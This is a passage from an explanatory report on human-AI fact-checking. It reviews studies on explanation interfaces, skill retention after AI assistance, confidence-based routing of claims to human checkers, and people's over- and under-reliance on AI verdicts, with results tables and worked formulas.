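An explanation's layout can also make it hard to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 125 undergraduates and school mathematics problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026). Each student judged whether each of ten step-by-step solutions from a language model was right, and identified the faulty step in any they thought was wrong.

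One group read the solution as plain text. Each of the other three saw the same reasoning in a different interactive format: highlighted text, something like computer code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. All three formats put a summary of the problem next to the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

| | Plain text | Highlighted text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
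| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

We can't tell from the first row whether an interface made students more skilled or only more suspicious, because just one of the ten solutions each student saw was correct. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. An interface that made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores even if it didn't help them understand anything.

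The second row is better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't reveal which step is wrong. The graph group was 19 points ahead of the plain-text group there. The differences in time were too small to be reliable. (The paper also gives an identical overall test result for all three rows, which is very unlikely and probably a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own results and don't depend on it.)

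Finding the wrong step in a solution is similar to finding the false sub-fact in a claim, so a good layout could help an editor too. The Russell claim would suit a graph especially well, because its checks depend on one another. A reader could follow the arrows from the show VJ Logan won to its host and then to the film, and see which sub-fact is false.

The comparison is also weaker because students had everything they needed on the screen, and a careful person could redo the calculation, while checking a sub-fact takes evidence from outside the claim, which the search sometimes doesn't find. In many composite claims, the sub-facts also don't depend on each other, so there is no line of reasoning to follow. A clear layout can show that the AI rejected the membership sub-fact, but the reader still has to check what the WTO wrote.

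The study by Zhou and colleagues also doesn't show that people benefit from seeing the steps, because the plain-text group saw them too. A study by He and colleagues compared people who saw the steps with people who didn't, and seeing them didn't help. But its display put the AI's answers next to the sub-facts without the highlighting or summaries that Zhou and colleagues used, so a better layout might have changed the result.

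### What people can do once the AI is gone

All of these experiments measured people while they had help. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) also tested people ten days later, without help. Althea is a fact-checking system that lets people choose how to investigate a claim. They can look up the source's record, search for existing fact-checks, read the best arguments on each side, or have the system split the claim into sub-questions and find evidence for each. On AVeriTeC, Althea had a macro-F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the best of three other systems.

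The experiment had 961 participants in four groups:

- *Exploratory:* people chose among Althea's tools and updated their judgement as evidence came in.
- *Summary:* people saw Althea's suggested verdict with its evidence and sources.
- *Self-search:* people checked the claim with whatever websites and tools they would normally use.
- *Random news:* people read unrelated articles and checked nothing.

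| Correct judgements | Exploratory | Summary | Self-search | Random news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 83.5% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Ten days later, same claims | 58.3% | 57.5% | – | 49.3% |
| Ten days later, new claims | 58.7% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 61.4% |

In the first session, both Althea groups did about 10 points better than people who searched on their own. The exploratory group used Althea's tools about twice as often per claim as the summary group but was no more accurate. For somebody who only needs the right answer now, the summary was as good and took fewer steps.

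Ten days later, both groups' accuracy had fallen by more than 25 points, even on claims they had already checked. On new claims, they did no better than people who had only read the news. The self-search group got 77% of the new claims right. Churina and colleagues attribute this to practice, since these people had worked out their own verdicts the first time and skills that take effort to learn often last longer.

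That explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. The researchers recruited the self-search group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 46% of the group came back for the second session, compared with 67 to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been keener or better at the task. They were also the only ones who had practised checking claims without Althea, as everyone had to do in the second session. The researchers report that the group still led after a worst-case correction for dropouts, but such a correction can't replace random assignment.

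*Althea* also leaves open whether it helps to withhold the verdict. Its introduction says the exploratory version gives no verdict, but its discussion counts that version's users among the people who received a verdict after reviewing the evidence. The equal scores of the two Althea groups therefore can't show that people do as well without a verdict.

The experiment didn't test people separately on claims that Althea got wrong, and nearly all of its claims already had a professional fact-check for the system to find. So the 84% accuracy was achieved with a system that is usually right, on claims somebody had already checked. We can't tell from it how many people would notice if Althea falsely told them that half of the WTO's members had never joined the GATS.

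## Which checks should go to a person and which to the AI?

The AI can decide the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to people. This method, called routing by confidence, spares people most of the checking. In two large experiments on factual statements, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Both experiments routed whole statements, so how well it works for single sub-facts is still unknown.

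### When routing helps

Suppose the AI passes a share $q$ of all cases to people. On those cases people are right with probability $h$, and the AI would have been right with probability $a$. The AI still decides everything else, so

$$\text{gain over the AI alone} = q\,(h - a).$$

Sending people the checks the AI is unsure about helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on those checks. This can be true even if people are less accurate on average, as long as the AI does badly enough when it is unsure. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, people receive a typical sample of checks, and the results get worse if people are less accurate on average.

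A fixed confidence cut-off doesn't account for which cases people are good at. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a model to either answer or defer to an expert, so the model can also learn where the expert tends to be right. The paper tests the method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

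Researchers at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, in a study published in October 2025 and later revised. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned the task from examples written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into sub-facts.
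2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each one.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It explained and rated each sub-fact.
5. It called the sentence accurate only if every sub-fact was accurate, which is the strict rule again.

The researchers ran this 50 times per sentence and kept the runs with a valid format, about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 0.61. The researchers sent sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less to crowd workers, who could search the web themselves, and combined the workers' answers by majority vote.

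| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% (people decide) |
| Routing, people also see the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% (people decide) |

(An appendix to the study gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same measure as the 80.6%. Either way, people were behind the AI overall.)

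The third row follows from the formula. People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences.

### Which help to give people on the hard cases

The researchers then tried to make people better at the sentences they received. They compared ten groups with about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

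- One group saw only the search queries and results.
- Another saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected from them.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence score.
- The last group saw a debate, in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. They count each person's answers separately, without a majority vote:

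| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

The search results and quotations were the only help that reliably raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but they lost most of that gain on the sentences the AI got wrong. This fits the earlier comparisons of evidence with explanations.

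People relied too much on the AI when they saw its overall verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence score. The verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but that drop could be chance. Search results alone and the debate had no reliable effect. The debate group had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, and had to read twice as much text as any other group, so some people may have ignored the debate.

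Evidence can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have misread the right page.

It is a bad idea to show people the AI's verdict on the sentences it passes to them, because the AI is wrong on about two in five of those, compared with about one in eight of all 1,918 sentences. Showing the verdict could do harm on these sentences even if it works well on ordinary ones.

The researchers offered some people double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

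### Why the help stopped working

In a later round, more practised people from the same pool rated all the sentences. Their individual accuracy without help was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the round with ten groups.

The search results and quotations no longer reliably changed these people's accuracy. Seeing the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%. Routing was still more accurate than the AI alone, at 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had the search results and quotations.

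A likely reason is that people had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. But people chose whether to come back, so the study can't rule out that those who did were already better at the task when they started.

This also casts doubt on the 91.3%. That figure uses answers people gave with evidence in a later round, which was open to everyone who had taken part before. The 89.3% for routing without help uses answers from the first round. In the later round, practised people without help individually scored 74.1% on the hard sentences, almost as much as the 75.1% for those with evidence. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, a possibility the researchers also raise.

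### Would the cut-off work on new sentences?

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report accuracy. A cut-off chosen this way partly fits chance features of those sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller. The gain was only about 30 sentences, so a few lucky results could make a difference. In the later round the best cut-offs were between 0.62 and 0.72, which suggests that the choice doesn't depend much on who does the rating. But that round used the same sentences, so it doesn't show how well the cut-off would work on new ones.

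The remedy is to choose the cut-off using one part of the data and report accuracy on another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* does this, keeping 60% of its questions for the final test.

A later paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), is less optimistic about routing in general. Across 260 set-ups, routing gained little on average over the better of the two sources, even though the paper picked the best routing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results. One problem is that the AI's confidence was only a moderate guide to its accuracy. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance.

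AI help could also interfere with the routing. In the same paper, people with AI help became more confident, so the system chose their answers more often. The combined result was 0.5 points lower than with unassisted people, a difference that could be due to chance.

When an AI rarely abstains, abstention is a poor signal for deciding which checks to send to a person, because the AI's confident mistakes are not sent. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, a small study, the AI recognised 12 of 29 misleading claims and people recognised 15, and both judged most of the others to be verified. The AI answered "unverifiable" for only one of 79 claims. If a system had sent people only the claims on which the AI abstained, they would have received that one claim and missed nearly all of the AI's errors.

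### People who could have followed a confident AI

The DeepMind researchers had to collect new ratings for every form of help they wanted to test. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky look for a way to predict which arrangement will work best without trying them all.

Their method needs one curve. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that 70% of the statements with $x = 0.7$ really are true. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see that number. The AI alone would be right with probability $x$ if it answers "true" and $1-x$ if it answers "false", so the rule is

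$$\text{send the statement to a person if } V(x) > \max(x,\ 1-x).$$

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see, not on how the AI produced it or which other cases the AI handles alone.

The statements came from FEVEROUS, the source of the GATS claim, and the AI was GPT-4o without internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability, had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of winning another $20.

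People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people would have done better by following it, so those two numbers became the cut-offs.

In the second stage, 2,000 new people tried five arrangements. This is a stricter test than DeepMind's, because the cut-offs came from earlier participants:

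| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

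The predictions were close. Routing beat both the AI alone and every arrangement in which people decided everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the routed statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Such a small gain makes sense because a probability near 50% contains little information. Both experiments suggest that little is lost when the AI passes a hard case to a person without giving its opinion.

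### Why people did worse than the AI on easy cases

Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's answer too little weight when it was confident. In the arrangement with three rough probabilities, for instance, people who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time. They would have been right 81% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI.

The main cause was people's overconfidence in their own conclusions. In the first stage, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's number would raise it by only 0.1.

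People also tried less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% probability. The researchers estimate that this made people's own judgements only slightly worse, so the lower effort probably doesn't explain most of their mistakes.

Two differences could explain why people ignored the AI too much here but believed it too much in the DeepMind study. Agarwal and colleagues found the problem where the AI was confident and usually right, while the over-reliance in the DeepMind study appeared on sentences where the AI was unsure and often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also showed people a bare probability, which gives no argument that could persuade them. In both studies people were poor at judging when to follow the AI, and routing takes part of that decision away from them.

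### How much is left for people with a newer AI?

Agarwal and colleagues also used their curve to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026:

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Routing | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

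(The GPT-4o column differs slightly from the earlier results because it covers a sample of 5,000 statements.)

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points before rounding. If people decided every statement, accuracy would be more than three points lower than with the AI alone.

No one has tested these predictions on people, and even 0.4 points may be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that a person who sees "50%" from GPT-5.6 Sol will do as well as a person who saw "50%" from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had no internet access, so it often gave uncertain answers about things that anybody could look up. If a newer model is still at 50% after searching the web, a person with a Google link will probably struggle too.

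FEVEROUS also has labeling problems. The researchers looked at 20 of the newer model's supposed errors and found that 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label. With so few real errors left, small gains from human help are hard to measure on this collection.

### Routing a single sub-fact

The DeepMind system rated every sub-fact but routed whole sentences, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't split their statements. Routing each sub-fact separately would let a person check only the doubtful part of a claim.

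Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The AI judges the three sub-facts of the GATS claim and is 99% sure about the treaty, 95% sure about the purpose and 60% sure about membership. Suppose it is right exactly that often, a person is right on 75% of any sub-facts, and all mistakes are independent. The strict rule combines the judgements:

| Who judges the sub-facts | Correct verdicts if the claim is true | Correct verdicts if only membership is false |
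|---|---|---|
| AI judges all three | 56% | 62% |
| Person judges membership, AI the rest | 71% | 76% |
| Person judges all three | 42% | 86% |

For the true claim, the middle row is $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.75 = 71\%$. If both versions of the claim are equally common, routing is right 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the person and 59% for the AI. Routing also leaves the person only one sub-fact to check instead of three.

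Routing checks to a person doesn't help with every doubtful claim. If a true claim has ten sub-facts and the AI is 95% sure of each, the AI has only a 60% chance of getting them all right. But a person who is right 75% of the time would do worse on each one, so none of the checks should go to the person.

In practice, this would require a reliable confidence score for each sub-fact. Repeating the whole process, as the DeepMind system did, doesn't give one directly, because each run splits the claim anew and a sub-fact in one run may have no counterpart in the next. A system could instead split the claim once and have the verifier judge each sub-fact many times.

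Somebody would also have to measure how accurate people are on the sub-facts that are hard for the AI. The 75% in the illustration is close to the 73% people scored in He and colleagues' experiment, but the 73% is an average over easy and hard sub-facts. If people were right on fewer than 60% of the hard ones, giving the membership sub-fact to a person would make the verdict worse. The cut-off would need testing on claims that weren't used to choose it.

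Comparing runs also can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, such as one caused by an outdated page. Having people check a random sample of the sub-facts the AI is confident about would at least show how often this happens.

A person would still have to check the list of sub-facts for omissions before routing starts, because a missing sub-fact, such as the implied comparison in Biden's claim about crime, has no confidence score.
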